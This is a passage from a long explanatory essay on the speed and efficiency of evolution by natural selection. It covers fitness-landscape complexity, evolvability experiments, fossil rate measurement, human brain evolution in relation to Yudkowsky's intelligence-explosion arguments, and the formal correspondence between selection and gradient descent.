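Kaznatcheev asks how the length of the climb grows with n, the number of positions that can mutate. Computer scientists distinguish polynomial growth, such as n², from exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Kaznatcheev uses the NK model, a standard family of artificial landscapes in which each position's contribution to fitness depends on its own variant and those at K other positions. When K is 0, mutations don't interact, and any uphill walk reaches the single peak within n steps. When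 K is 1, a computer can still find the highest peak in polynomial time.

The search can become much harder at K = 2. Kaznatcheev proves that some of these landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak, even a local one, is exponentially long. A second result assumes that certain local search problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe. Under that assumption, no kind of evolution, including those with sex, drift and many competing mutations, can find a local peak in polynomial time on every such landscape.

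Even a landscape with only one peak can be hard to climb. Kaznatcheev adapts a theorem about an optimization method to construct such a landscape, with no traps like A and B. From every genotype, some uphill path reaches the peak in at most n steps. Yet a population that picks its uphill steps at random usually takes a number of steps that grows faster than any power of n.

These are worst cases, and the proofs do not show how common they are in nature. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, studied random landscapes in which each position interacts with a fixed fraction of the others. Very close to the maximum fitness, there are no paths that stay at that level. At a given lower level, such a path very probably exists if the fraction is small enough, though a population might still fail to find it.

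Fitness on a real landscape also has a limited range, so most steps in an exponentially long climb must be tiny. In a population of N, selection has little effect on mutations whose advantage is well below 1/N, so drift would dominate long before the population reached the peak. In practice, the result means that a population may never reach a peak, though it could still improve quickly at first.

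Kaznatcheev concludes that biologists should stop assuming organisms sit at local peaks and instead treat them as always having room to adapt. Lenski's bacteria fit that description, but Kaznatcheev acknowledges that the bacteria could instead be crossing small valleys between a series of easily reached peaks, and the fitness measurements can't rule this out.

### Searching without a slope

All these landscapes have uphill steps. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) ask how long a population takes to find a new function when most sequences don't perform it at all. In their basic model, by contrast, the landscape is flat outside a target region around one ideal DNA sequence, so a population outside that region drifts.

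Drift tends to lead away from the target. Suppose half the letters match the ideal sequence. A random mutation has a one-in-two chance of spoiling a correct letter, but only a one-in-six chance of correcting a wrong one, because two of the three possible replacements are also wrong. These chances are equal when a quarter of the letters match, as in a typical random sequence. If the function requires noticeably more matches, the average search time is exponential in the length of the sequence. Running many searches in parallel from distant starting points doesn't help enough, and neither does recombination.

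Chatterjee and colleagues propose that evolution gets around this by repeatedly starting near the target. Gene duplication can keep producing spare copies of a gene that already does something similar. If a copy of 1,000 letters has two wrong ones, the chance that its next two mutations correct both is about one in 4.5 million. A few million new copies should be enough, even though most of them mutate away from the target. With three wrong letters, the chance falls to one in 4.5 billion, so the search is feasible only if evolution has already produced a gene very close to the target.

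Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist, approached the same problem through learning theory. In his 2009 definition, a genome computes a response to each set of conditions, and fitness measures how well its responses agree with ideal ones. A class of ideal responses is evolvable if mutation and selection can reliably get close to any of them with a polynomial number of organisms and generations. When signals are random and independent, rules such as "respond when these three signals are all present" are evolvable. Rules such as "respond when an odd number of these signals are present" are not, because a rule that leaves out one signal does no better than chance, so selection cannot favor it for being nearly right. Kaznatcheev calls the theory a beautiful synthesis but notes that biologists had not taken it up. In biology, evolvability usually means a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable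 variation, and that capacity can itself change.

### Can selection favour faster evolution?

Yudkowsky argued that speeding up evolution is no reason for a trait to evolve. He is right about benefits that arrive too late for selection to act on, but his requirement that an improvement to the search help within about two generations is too strict. Some improvements do help at once, as in the race against parasites, but in asexual microbes selection can favor an improvement whose benefit arrives much later.

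The simplest case is mutators, organisms whose faulty DNA repair gives them more mutations of every kind. Suppose one bacterium in 100,000 mutates 100 times as fast as the rest. Mutators then produce about one in 1,000 of the population's beneficial mutations. If one of those mutations takes over, the faulty repair gene hitchhikes with it, unless sex separates the two.

This happened repeatedly in Lenski's experiment. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that six of the 12 populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original. Fitness rose faster in the mutator populations, but most of them later evolved lower mutation rates. In the sequenced yeast populations, Johnson and colleagues found only one likely mutator, with a modest increase. So hitchhiking can speed up the search, but how often it does varies between organisms,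 and the higher mutation rate may not last.

Other mutations affect how useful later mutations will be. *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations* (Ferrare and Good, 2024) describes two *E. coli* strains from Lenski's experiment, one about 4% less fit than the other. When researchers replayed their evolution 20 times, the less fit strain consistently overtook the other after about 900 generations because it had better improvements available.

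Ferrare and Good worked out when selection favours such a strain. In a large asexual population, a lineage has to gain several more beneficial mutations before it takes over, so the quality of those mutations affects its chances. For a population of 100 million, with a typical advantage of 1% and one beneficial mutation per 100,000 births, their formulas imply that a mutation with no immediate effect that makes later improvements 20% larger is more than 20 times as likely to fix as a neutral one. A mutation that instead makes beneficial mutations 20% more frequent is only about twice as likely to fix as a neutral one. The lineage needs about four more mutations to take over, which takes very roughly 900 generations, and effects that appear later than that barely change its chances.

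In the same population, selection can also favour a mutation that makes all further adaptation impossible, even if its immediate advantage is under 2%. Yudkowsky was therefore right that selection doesn't plan for the long run, although the short run lasts hundreds of generations in large asexual populations.

*Wanted*, a 2026 paper on the population genetics of biological noise, argues that selection for evolvability requires no foresight, contrary to what some critics claim. Extra variation always produces harmful variants as well as useful ones. Selection increases variation only when the benefits outweigh the harm while the lineages are still competing, and otherwise reduces it.

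### Bacteria that evolved a faster switch

Wagner (2022) found little experimental evidence that evolvability had evolved because selection favoured it. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, then tried to produce it by making whole lineages compete. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with two forms. One makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of still liquid, while the other makes none and can live within an existing mat. Each form creates conditions that favour mutants with the other form.

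The experiment had four groups of eight lineages, and every lineage had to switch form repeatedly. A mat-forming lineage had six days to produce a mutant without cellulose, and that mutant's descendants then had three days to produce a mat-former. Each round started from a single colony, so the next switch always needed a new mutation. Lineages that failed went extinct and were replaced by copies of surviving lineages.

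In two groups, the winners were general mutators, with mutation rates 300 and 350 times the original. A third group died out. In the fourth, the overall mutation rate did not change, but one lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated extremely fast.

This stretch lies in a gene that helps control cellulose. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so an extra copy of a seven-letter sequence shifts how cells read everything after it and disables the gene. Losing the copy switches the gene back on. Repeated sequences also make the copying machinery slip, which adds or removes further copies. With five extra copies, these slips were about 10,000 times as frequent as in the ancestor. As this kind of switching became common, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

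The way this stretch evolved answers Yudkowsky's objection. Earlier mutations had repeatedly damaged the gene and then compensated by making the cell use it more, eventually about 30 times as much. Heavier use of a gene makes slips in it more likely. Each of these mutations spread because it produced the form the bacteria needed at that moment. The higher rate of slipping was a side effect, which competition between lineages then favored.

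Fast switching also had an unexpected benefit, because it more often came with other mutations, some of which raised fitness. When bacteria lost cellulose by changing the number of repeats, 21% of the switches came with at least one additional mutation, compared with 6% of other switches, probably because an early switch left more time for additional mutations to spread.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) presents the result as evolution gaining what looks like foresight, though the bacteria were prepared only for a switch their ancestors had already made dozens of times. Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived and think such strict competition between lineages is rare in nature. They expect something close to it in disease-causing bacteria, which face recurring immune attacks and often have similar DNA repeats.

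General mutators and local switches help in different environments. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of evolvability in self-copying computer programs. Changes in what mutations tended to produce helped the programs adapt again to familiar environments, while higher mutation rates helped them adapt to entirely new ones.

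### Changing goals and learning

Past environments can also shape how mutations affect the whole organism. In 2007 Nadav Kashtan, Elad Noor and Uri Alon reported simulations in which switching between related goals made evolution faster than keeping one goal fixed. For example, a circuit might first have to detect whether the inputs differ within both of two pairs, and later whether they differ within at least one. Both goals require comparing the inputs in each pair, so a circuit with a separate part for each comparison can switch between the goals with few mutations.

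*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains the effect with a model that can be solved exactly. With one fixed goal, the population spends most of its time on plateaus, where changes make almost no difference to fitness. Those plateaus are steep slopes under the other goal, so switching between the two keeps the population moving toward the modular design. The speed-up is larger for harder goals. But most goals chosen at random share no parts, and switching between them only disrupts the search.

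*Facilitated Variation* adds that genomes evolved in this way contain information about past goals. Small mutations at certain positions trigger large, useful changes in one part of the organism without changing the others. This genome structure prepares the organism for new goals only if they resemble the old ones.

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry extended this idea into a general comparison of evolution and learning. Selection gradually changes how genes regulate each other, and so changes which bodies mutations are likely to produce, much as training changes which outputs a neural network is likely to produce. A learning system that memorises its examples does badly on new ones, and a population that has adapted too closely to past environments can likewise do badly in new ones. *How evolution learns to generalise* tested this in simulated organisms by freezing the evolved gene interactions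 and giving the rest of the genome 2,500 generations to reach each target. Organisms that had evolved in noisy environments generalised better and adapted faster. Because these are models with chosen targets, they show that evolution can learn in this sense, but not how much it does so in nature.

Learning during an organism's life can also change the search, even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates organisms with 20 connections in their brains. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible arrangements is useful. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections is no fitter than one with none, so selection can't favor organisms that are closer to the useful arrangement.

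Hinton and Nowlan let each gene either fix its connection correctly, fix it wrongly or leave it open. In the starting population of 1,000, half the genes were open and a quarter were of each fixed type. Each organism made up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections and stopped if it found the useful arrangement. Its fitness was

1 + 19n/1,000

where n is the number of guesses it had left. An organism with any wrong connection could never succeed and had a fitness of 1.

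Learning turns the single spike in the fitness landscape into a slope. An organism with ten correct genes and ten left open to learning has about 1,000 arrangements to try, and its average fitness is roughly 8. With one more correct gene, it has half as many to try, and its average fitness is nearly 12. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. In the simulation, wrong genes vanished within a few dozen generations.

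However, many open genes remained. An organism with five open connections needs about 32 guesses, and its fitness is only 3% lower than that of an organism born with all 20 correct. Learning first helps selection find the right genes, then hides most of the remaining genetic differences. Random noise can help for the same reason as guessing. Telescopic Turnip describes simulations of genetic circuits in which fluctuations let selection detect good designs near the current one, so working oscillators evolved sooner.

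### Is the search separate from what it finds?

These cases make it hard to sort evolved traits into an object level and a meta level. The seven-letter repeat changes the bacterium by switching a gene off, and it also changes the search by making the next switch more likely. Yudkowsky came close to accepting this in *Life's Story Continues*, where he called it a matter of taste whether cells count as a change to the search.

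Ferrare and Good's approach is more useful because it gives each mutation two values: its immediate effect on fitness and its effect on the rates and benefits of later mutations. Epistasis is common, so many mutations will have both kinds of effect. The distinction between levels therefore still applies to effects, but it can't be used to divide mutations into two groups.

An evolved trait can itself be a search process. When the human immune system refines its antibodies, an enzyme raises the mutation rate in the antibody genes about a millionfold. Cells whose antibodies work better then multiply, and the process typically stops after six to eight DNA changes, within days. This search is far faster than the evolution that produced it, but a person's children don't inherit the improved antibodies. *Puzzles in modern biology. II. Language, cancer and the recursive processes* (Frank, Wilkins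 and Gardner, 2016) describes evolutionary systems generally as hierarchies of processes that together determine how fast innovations arise and spread.

The cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection is the same in all of these cases, but how often mutations occur, where they fall and what they do can change greatly. None of these cases shows one improvement to the search leading to a better one, and so on without limit.

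The repeats in Barnett's bacteria could have caused such a runaway, since more copies cause more slips and slips can add more copies. But in the main experiment, every lineage that gained copies later fell back to one. The populations were large enough to switch without an extreme mutation rate, so keeping one had little benefit. In populations 30 times smaller, with only 24 hours per switch, the surviving lineages gained eight extra copies on average and as many as 16. The feedback depended on how strongly selection favored faster switching.

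## Fossils, genomes and human ancestry: reading speed from history

No experiment has run long enough to produce anything like the first animals or a human brain. Biologists have to use fossils and DNA to estimate how fast selection worked on that scale, and the rates from both are easy to misread.

### How biologists measure evolutionary rates

The simplest unit for measuring the rate of evolution in fossils is the darwin, which is a change by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a million years. Memorial University's *Quantification of evolutionary change* gives the example of human brain volume, which grew from 850 to 1,330 cubic centimetres in a million years. The natural logarithm of 1,330/850 is 0.45, so the rate was about 0.45 darwins.

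But selection works from one generation to the next, so Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, prefers the haldane, a change of one standard deviation per generation. If brain volume within a population has a standard deviation of 10% of the average, the same growth is about 4.5 standard deviations, or roughly 0.0001 haldanes when spread over 40,000 generations.

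To measure how fast DNA changes, biologists count the differences between two species, correct for positions that have changed more than once, and divide by the time since the species split, which they date using fossils. A "relaxed clock" is a statistical model that lets the rate differ between branches of the family tree.

None of these units measures optimization. A useless change in size scores the same in darwins as a useful one, and many DNA changes make no difference to fitness. A burst in these rates shows that organisms changed quickly, which is only indirect evidence that they were improving quickly.

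### Why short intervals look fast

In 1983 Philip Gingerich collected evolutionary rates measured over time spans that differed by seven orders of magnitude and found that the shortest spans gave by far the highest rates. Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021), in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, report the same pattern for DNA and for the formation of new species. A speed-up in evolution toward the present can't explain this pattern, because short intervals deep in the fossil record also give high rates.

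Dividing by time is enough to create the pattern. The table gives the rate, in darwins, that a biologist would typically calculate in four invented cases where nothing speeds up or slows down.

| What the trait does | Over 1,000 years | Over 100,000 years | Over 10 million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows steadily, measured perfectly | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Grows steadily, measured with a 2% error | 20 | 0.2 | 0.012 |
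| Fluctuates by 5% around a fixed size | 50 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Wanders at random, by 10% in 100,000 years | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the second row, the error is the same size for every interval, but so little real change happens in 1,000 years that the calculated rate is 2,000 times too high. In the last row, steps in opposite directions partly cancel, so the net change grows only with the square root of time.

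This can easily produce an apparent burst. If a trait wanders at random through a geological interval of one million years and then one of 20 million, its rate of change will look about 4.5 times higher in the shorter interval. If the trait only fluctuates around a fixed size, the rate will look 20 times higher.

Biologists disagree about how much of the pattern in real data is an artifact. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, shuffled 5,886 measurements of body-size change so that each was paired with the time span of another comparison. A model fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates, and models fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average. O'Meara and Beaulieu attribute the pattern to errors of measurement and sampling. But the shuffle shows only that the amount of change had little to do with the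 time available, which would also be true if body size really fluctuated around a fixed value.

De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, simulated several such processes and got falling rates from most of them. They also found the pattern in fish that had changed within a single generation, where evolution between generations can't be the cause. They report that differences in time span explain over 99% of the variation among six datasets, but this result is less secure because the figure drops to 39% without the body-size data.

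Some of the pattern is probably biological. *Three modes of evolution?* (2024) reports that changes in fossil series are about as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand. If those changes are real, populations can evolve much faster than they usually do over long periods, and selection mostly keeps them near where they started. Harmon and colleagues also think that long quiet periods with short pulses of change may be common. Either way, a slow average over millions of years doesn't show that the search was slow, because the population may have had, in Yudkowsky's terms, no slope to climb.

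### How fast was the Cambrian explosion?

The Cambrian explosion is the standard example of sudden progress in evolution. Most major groups of animals appear in the fossil record within perhaps 20 million years, beginning around 540 million years ago. In *Rates of phenotypic and genomic evolution during the Cambrian explosion*, Lee, Soubrier and Edgecombe (2013) estimated that the anatomy and DNA of arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs, changed about five times as fast during this period as they have since. At that rate, 20 million years would produce as much change as 100 million years at the later rate.

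The estimate depends on when arthropods originated. Budd and Mann (2020), in *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution*, point out that Lee's team assumed an origin about 555 million years ago, and that an earlier origin would give lower initial rates because the same changes would be spread over more time.

Budd and Mann nevertheless think the late date is about right. Fossils of five successively narrower groups of animals appear in the expected order, roughly five to ten million years apart. In Budd and Mann's simulations, fossils rarely appeared in that order if each group had typically existed for much more than ten million years before leaving any.

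Their more general worry is that anyone who studies only surviving groups will see an early burst of new species, even if the underlying rates never changed. They simulate groups in which a species splits in two at a rate of 0.544 per million years and dies out at a rate of 0.5. The number of species grows at 0.044 per million years on average, but a group that starts as a single species has about an 8% chance of surviving. In the groups that survive, the first species must have split before it could die out. The rates imply that these groups start out adding species at 1.044 per million years, about 24 times the average rate.

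Choosing unusually large groups adds a similar bias, and arthropods are the largest group of animals. These biases concern numbers of species, so they affect rates of anatomical change only if anatomy changes mainly when species split. The evidence that it does is mixed, but in Lee's data the rates of anatomical change and species splitting declined together, so the amount of change per new branch stayed roughly constant.

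*Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to 16 major animal groups, using 203 genes and 2,232 anatomical characters. Most of the fastest change came in the Ediacaran period, before the Cambrian. DNA evolved fastest in the middle of the Ediacaran and anatomy around its end, and the two rates were barely correlated. The timing for anatomy was consistent across three competing sets of dates, while the timing for DNA was less so.

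Guo and colleagues call the acceleration modest, with peak rates generally about ten times the background. Rates on individual branches can be far higher, and anatomy on the branch leading to arthropods changed about 90 times as fast as the average. The researchers put little trust in the apparent slowdown afterwards, because about two-thirds of the branches they sampled had formed by 500 million years ago. The later branches are long, and averaging over a long branch hides any short burst. This weakens Lee's comparison with later times more than it weakens the evidence that rates rose.

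### What would show that the search had changed?

A five- or tenfold increase doesn't require a new kind of search. In the simple model behind 2NUs², the number of beneficial mutations that fix per generation is 2NUs, so multiplying any one of the population, the supply of beneficial mutations or their typical advantage by five would produce five times as many changes. We can't tell from the fossils which of these happened.

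The main explanations lead to different predictions, at least in principle. If rising oxygen or some other environmental change was responsible, unrelated groups should have started evolving faster together, soon after the change appears in the chemistry of the rocks. If animals had opened up new ways of life, for example by burrowing or hunting, the groups that did so should have accelerated first and slowed down as competitors filled the same roles. If the search itself had changed, for example through a new system of gene control that made useful variation in body form more common, groups with that system should have evolved faster in many unrelated traits, and in new environments long afterwards.

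Guo and colleagues looked for such differences by sorting their characters into types. Developmental and reproductive characters accelerated first, in the early or middle Ediacaran, and were the only type to change unusually fast on the branch leading to all animals. Rates of change in feeding and locomotion characters peaked around the start of the Cambrian. This order fits the idea that changes in development made later variation easier. It also fits a simpler explanation, that animals needed a basic body before they could evolve jaws and legs. Traits also have to evolve before they can affect the environment, so any explanation would predict a delay between new traits and ecological change.

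Guo and colleagues conclude that most of the rates don't distinguish between the explanations. Better evidence would come from testing whether groups with a particular change in gene control went on to adapt faster than related groups without it. The Cambrian rates are compatible with Yudkowsky's view that multicellular bodies changed the slope and not the search, but they don't specifically support it.

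### Did human brains get harder to improve?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses human ancestry to examine whether intelligence gets harder to improve as it increases, which bears on how fast an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky puts the step from *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* at about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans at 1.8 million. He argues that if each gain were much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

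He raises the objection that the three species are arbitrary markers. Nobody has shown that the two steps were equally large. He replies that brain size, tools and signs of language seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly increasing pace.

Later work supports him on brain size. In 2024 Thomas Püschel and colleagues analysed about seven million years of fossils from the human line and its close relatives. They found that brains grew relative to bodies mainly by gradual increases within species, rather than by the jumps between species that earlier researchers had often pictured. The trend was steeper in later species.

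Brain size, however, is a poor measure of how hard the search was, because the growth from 850 to 1,330 cubic centimetres could have happened with almost no selection. If half the variation in brain size was heritable, removing the smallest-brained person in every 18,000 each generation would have been enough. Selection could have enlarged the brain much faster, so something else must have limited its growth, such as the energy a larger brain needs, the difficulty of childbirth or a lack of uses for a larger brain.

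Yudkowsky argues from the energy used by the human brain, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with fewer neurons. If more thinking brought little benefit, selection would favor a smaller brain that used less energy. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the increasing energy it required. This is convincing evidence that extra thinking was still beneficial, but it doesn't show that improvements were as easy to find as before.

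He also argues that if progress had become steadily harder, the leaders should have slowed down and other species should have nearly caught up. Many species are poisonous, and none is so far ahead that it has a monopoly on poison, but no other living species comes close to human language.

This is the weakest part of the case. Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours, were near rivals until they disappeared about 40,000 years ago. A species can eliminate its closest competitors even if its own evolution wasn't easy. Knowledge also accumulates once people can pass it on, so a small genetic advantage could have grown into a large difference in ability. And if larger brains didn't benefit chimpanzees in their way of life, there is little reason to expect their lineage to have evolved humanlike intelligence.

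### Stronger selection and smaller gains

Selection for intelligence may differ in strength between equally long periods. As human ancestors came to depend more on tools and cooperation, more of their competition probably depended on intelligence. If selection on brains became ten times stronger but brains improved only twice as fast, each unit of selection produced a fifth as much improvement.

Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably intensified, perhaps greatly, but argues that the gains from single mutations can't have become very small, because mutations that helped so little would not have spread. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of fixation and takes about 1,800 generations, or 46,000 years, to reach it. With a 0.01% advantage, the chance falls to 0.02% and the time rises to about 4.6 million years, nearly as long as the whole period in question.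 He concludes that strong selection would be less likely to mean that returns had collapsed than that humans are much further ahead of chimpanzees than they seem.

The limit holds for a new mutation that has to spread by itself. But it applies to fitness, and as Yudkowsky concedes, a slight improvement in thinking can bring a large gain in fitness if people compete for mates or status by being a little cleverer than their rivals. The limit also doesn't constrain how often useful mutations occur. If they had become ten times rarer, progress would have slowed even if each one still gave a 1% advantage.

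Brain size, like height, depends on many genetic variants with small effects. Selection can shift the average by making hundreds of them slightly more or less common, without any single variant having a large advantage.

Yudkowsky was "shocked" by a 2007 estimate from John Hawks and colleagues that human genetic change had sped up about a hundredfold since the start of farming. They looked for long stretches of DNA that many people share, a sign that a variant spread recently, and explained the acceleration by population growth. But recombination breaks up such stretches over time, so the method detects recent selection much better than old selection. Ryan Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2011 that new mutations sweeping rapidly to fixation had not been a major part of human adaptation over the past 250,000 years.

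Ancient DNA avoids some of these problems because it shows variants becoming more or less common over time. In 2024 Ali Akbari and colleagues compared the DNA of living people with that of more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years. They found signs of selection at several hundred places in the genome, far more than earlier searches had. Some of the variants that became more common are associated today with higher scores on intelligence tests and more schooling, though nobody knows what effects they had 5,000 years ago.

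Strong recent selection therefore looks more plausible than it did in 2011, and it seems to have worked largely by shifting the frequencies of existing variants, which weakens Yudkowsky's argument from single mutations. The evidence doesn't confirm a hundredfold acceleration, because there is no comparable series of ancient DNA from a million years ago. This recent selection also came far too late to explain how the brain grew.

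The record rules out a sharp rise in difficulty unless selection on brains intensified just as sharply. Nobody has measured how strong that selection was, so the record is consistent with both constant and moderately diminishing returns.

### Observers see only the histories that produced them

The human line also has the problem that Budd and Mann found in arthropods. People study it because it went further than any other, so its pace is probably not typical of what selection achieves in brains. The question of how long intelligence took to evolve can also arise only on a planet where it did evolve.

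The "hard steps" model describes how such a selection effect changes the timing of events. Yudkowsky explains it with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, one after another. If each lock takes 100 hours on average, only about one lockpicker in 400 million will open all five in time. On average, those few will have spent about 50 minutes on each lock and have about 50 minutes left.

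They would have spent almost the same time on a lock that takes 1,000 hours on average. When a lock is this hard, the chance of opening it is nearly the same in every minute of the five hours. Extra difficulty makes success rarer but hardly affects when it happens. The times in the successful cases are therefore almost useless for working out which locks were hardest.

Robin Hanson applied this to the history of life in 1998. If intelligence required several steps that would each normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, observers should find those steps spread across their planet's past, with roughly equal gaps on average. Under this model, life's early appearance on Earth isn't good evidence that life starts easily, because observers could exist only if the first step left enough time for the others.

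Yudkowsky draws the narrower conclusion that the last stretch of evolution leading to humans was roughly as easy as it looks. He considers the origin of life and the first multicellular organisms plausible hard steps, but argues that the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short to contain one. With five hard steps in five billion years, a particular step would take less than five million years only about 0.5% of the time. It would take less than 50 million years, roughly the time he allows from mouse-like ancestors to humans, about 5% of the time.

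The calculation excludes only steps that are hard on the scale of a planet's lifetime. A step that normally takes 100 million years would count as easy, but the human line could still have been lucky to complete it in 5 million.

In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues questioned whether there were any hard steps. Scientists suspect them mainly because events such as the origin of complex cells seem to have happened only once. But an innovation can also look unique because the first lineages to evolve it filled the available roles and kept later versions from becoming established, or because other lineages that evolved it died out. Mills and colleagues propose that the timing of these innovations depended on the environment. Animals, for instance, could not have evolved before there was enough oxygen, however quickly selection might have produced them afterwards.

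On that view, the long delays reflect the planet's slow chemistry, while under the hard-steps model they reflect luck. They don't measure how efficiently selection was searching in either case. A handful of dates can't show which view is right, because randomly timed events often leave uneven gaps and the dates are uncertain. It would help to know whether each transition happened soon after conditions allowed it. Evidence that a supposedly unique transition also happened in a now-extinct lineage would count strongly against calling it a hard step.

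## Theory: when selection and gradient descent are the same calculation

Under certain assumptions, natural selection and gradient descent follow the same equation. This allows a more direct comparison than fossils and genomes do, since they reveal little about how efficiently selection searches. But the equation determines only the direction of the next step, and speed depends mostly on factors outside it.

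### From births and deaths to a gradient

The derivation starts from the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Let z be a trait, such as leg length, and w the number of surviving offspring that an individual leaves. A bar marks an average, and Δ marks a change. From one generation to the next, the average trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term contains the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents. The equation holds for any population, since it only splits the change in an average into two parts.

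Suppose half the wolves in a population have 70 cm legs and leave one surviving pup each, while the other half have 72 cm legs and leave three. The covariance between leg length and number of pups is 1, and the average number of pups is 2, so the first term is 0.5 cm. If pups have the same leg length as their parents, the second term is zero and the average leg length rises from 71 to 71.5 cm. If pups are only half as far from the average as their parents, the second term is −0.25 cm and the average leg length rises by 0.25 cm.

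Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, shows how the covariance becomes a gradient. Assume that offspring match their parents on average, so that the second term disappears. Assume also that the trait varies so little that fitness is close to a straight line across the population. If each extra centimetre adds b offspring, the covariance is b times the variance of the trait, and

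Δz̄ = Var(z) × b/w̄

For the wolves, the variance is 1, b is 1 and w̄ is 2, which gives 0.5 cm again. The ratio b/w̄ is the slope of log fitness. With several traits, the variance becomes a covariance matrix G, a table of how much each trait varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The result is the Lande equation, which Russell Lande developed in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = G × (gradient of log fitness)

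Biologists call the gradient here the selection gradient. It lists how strongly log fitness responds to each trait. Only heritable variation counts toward G.

A step of gradient descent changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = −η × (gradient of the loss)

where η is the learning rate, the multiplier that was 0.05 in the toy network. The terms match as follows.

| Lande equation | Gradient descent |
| --- | --- |
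| Average trait values, z̄ | Parameters, θ |
| Log fitness | Loss, with the sign reversed |
| Selection gradient | Gradient of the loss, with the sign reversed |
| Covariance matrix, G | Learning rate, η |

*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) points out that a population's variation acts as its learning rate. But the learning rate in gradient descent, η, is a single number that an engineer chooses, while a population's variation is a matrix, G, that it inherits from earlier generations.

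### How correlated traits bend the path

Suppose the average beak in a bird population is the right depth but ten standard deviations too short. Log fitness falls by 0.01 times the squared distance from the best beak, measured in standard deviations, so it falls equally fast in every direction. At the start, the selection gradient is 0.2 for length and 0 for depth.

If beak length and depth vary independently, beaks get 0.2 standard deviations longer but no deeper in the first generation. The population moves straight toward the peak and comes within one standard deviation of it after 114 generations.

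Now suppose many of the same genes affect both traits, so that length and depth have a correlation of 0.8. G then has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and the first step is

length: 1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2
depth: 0.8 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 = 0.16

Beaks get deeper even though the gradient for depth is initially zero. After 70 generations they are 5.8 standard deviations longer than at the start and 3.4 deeper than the optimum. Selection then makes them shallower, but slowly, because few birds have beaks that are both long and shallow. If G stays constant, the population takes 488 generations to get within one standard deviation of the peak, more than four times as long as without the correlation.

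If beak length and depth were perfectly correlated, beaks would stop changing once they were five standard deviations longer and five deeper. The slope there would still favour longer, shallower beaks, but no bird would have such a beak, and selection can't act in a direction without variation. Further change would require a mutation that affects length and depth separately.

### Theorems about small mutations

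The Lande equation describes a population that already has plenty of variation. A population that depends on new mutations can also follow the gradient if those mutations are tiny, equally likely in every direction, and rare enough that each one spreads or dies out before the next arises. By Haldane's result, a beneficial mutation with selective advantage s becomes fixed with probability 2s, and harmful ones disappear. A mutation at an angle to the gradient has a mirror image on the other side with the same s, so on average the sideways movements cancel and only uphill movement remains.

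The average change per generation works out as NUσ² times the gradient of log fitness. Here N is the population size, U is the chance that a newborn carries any new mutation, good or bad, and σ² is the variance of a mutation's effect on each trait. Population size is therefore part of the learning rate. The argument depends on six conditions:

- fitness depends only on the genotype and doesn't change over time
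- the genome behaves like a fixed list of continuous numbers
- mutations are equally likely in every direction
- mutations are vanishingly small
- only one mutation spreads at a time
- there is no recombination

With enough recombination, many mutations can spread at once and still add up to a gradient step, provided the whole population keeps mixing and no mutation changes the advantage of another.

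Under these conditions, mutations are equally likely in every direction and so small that curvature has a negligible effect on fitness. Only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any rule that favours fitter mutants will follow it on average.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a version for neural networks. Their procedure adds a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every parameter of a single network. It keeps the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔL), where β controls how strict the test is. As σ approaches zero, the average step approaches

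−(βσ²/2) × (gradient of the loss)

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the procedure rejects every change that raises the loss, the average step still follows the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Grimmer objects that this acceptance rule comes from physics, where β is an inverse temperature, and doesn't model births and deaths. That limits what the theorem can explain about biology but not what it proves about training.

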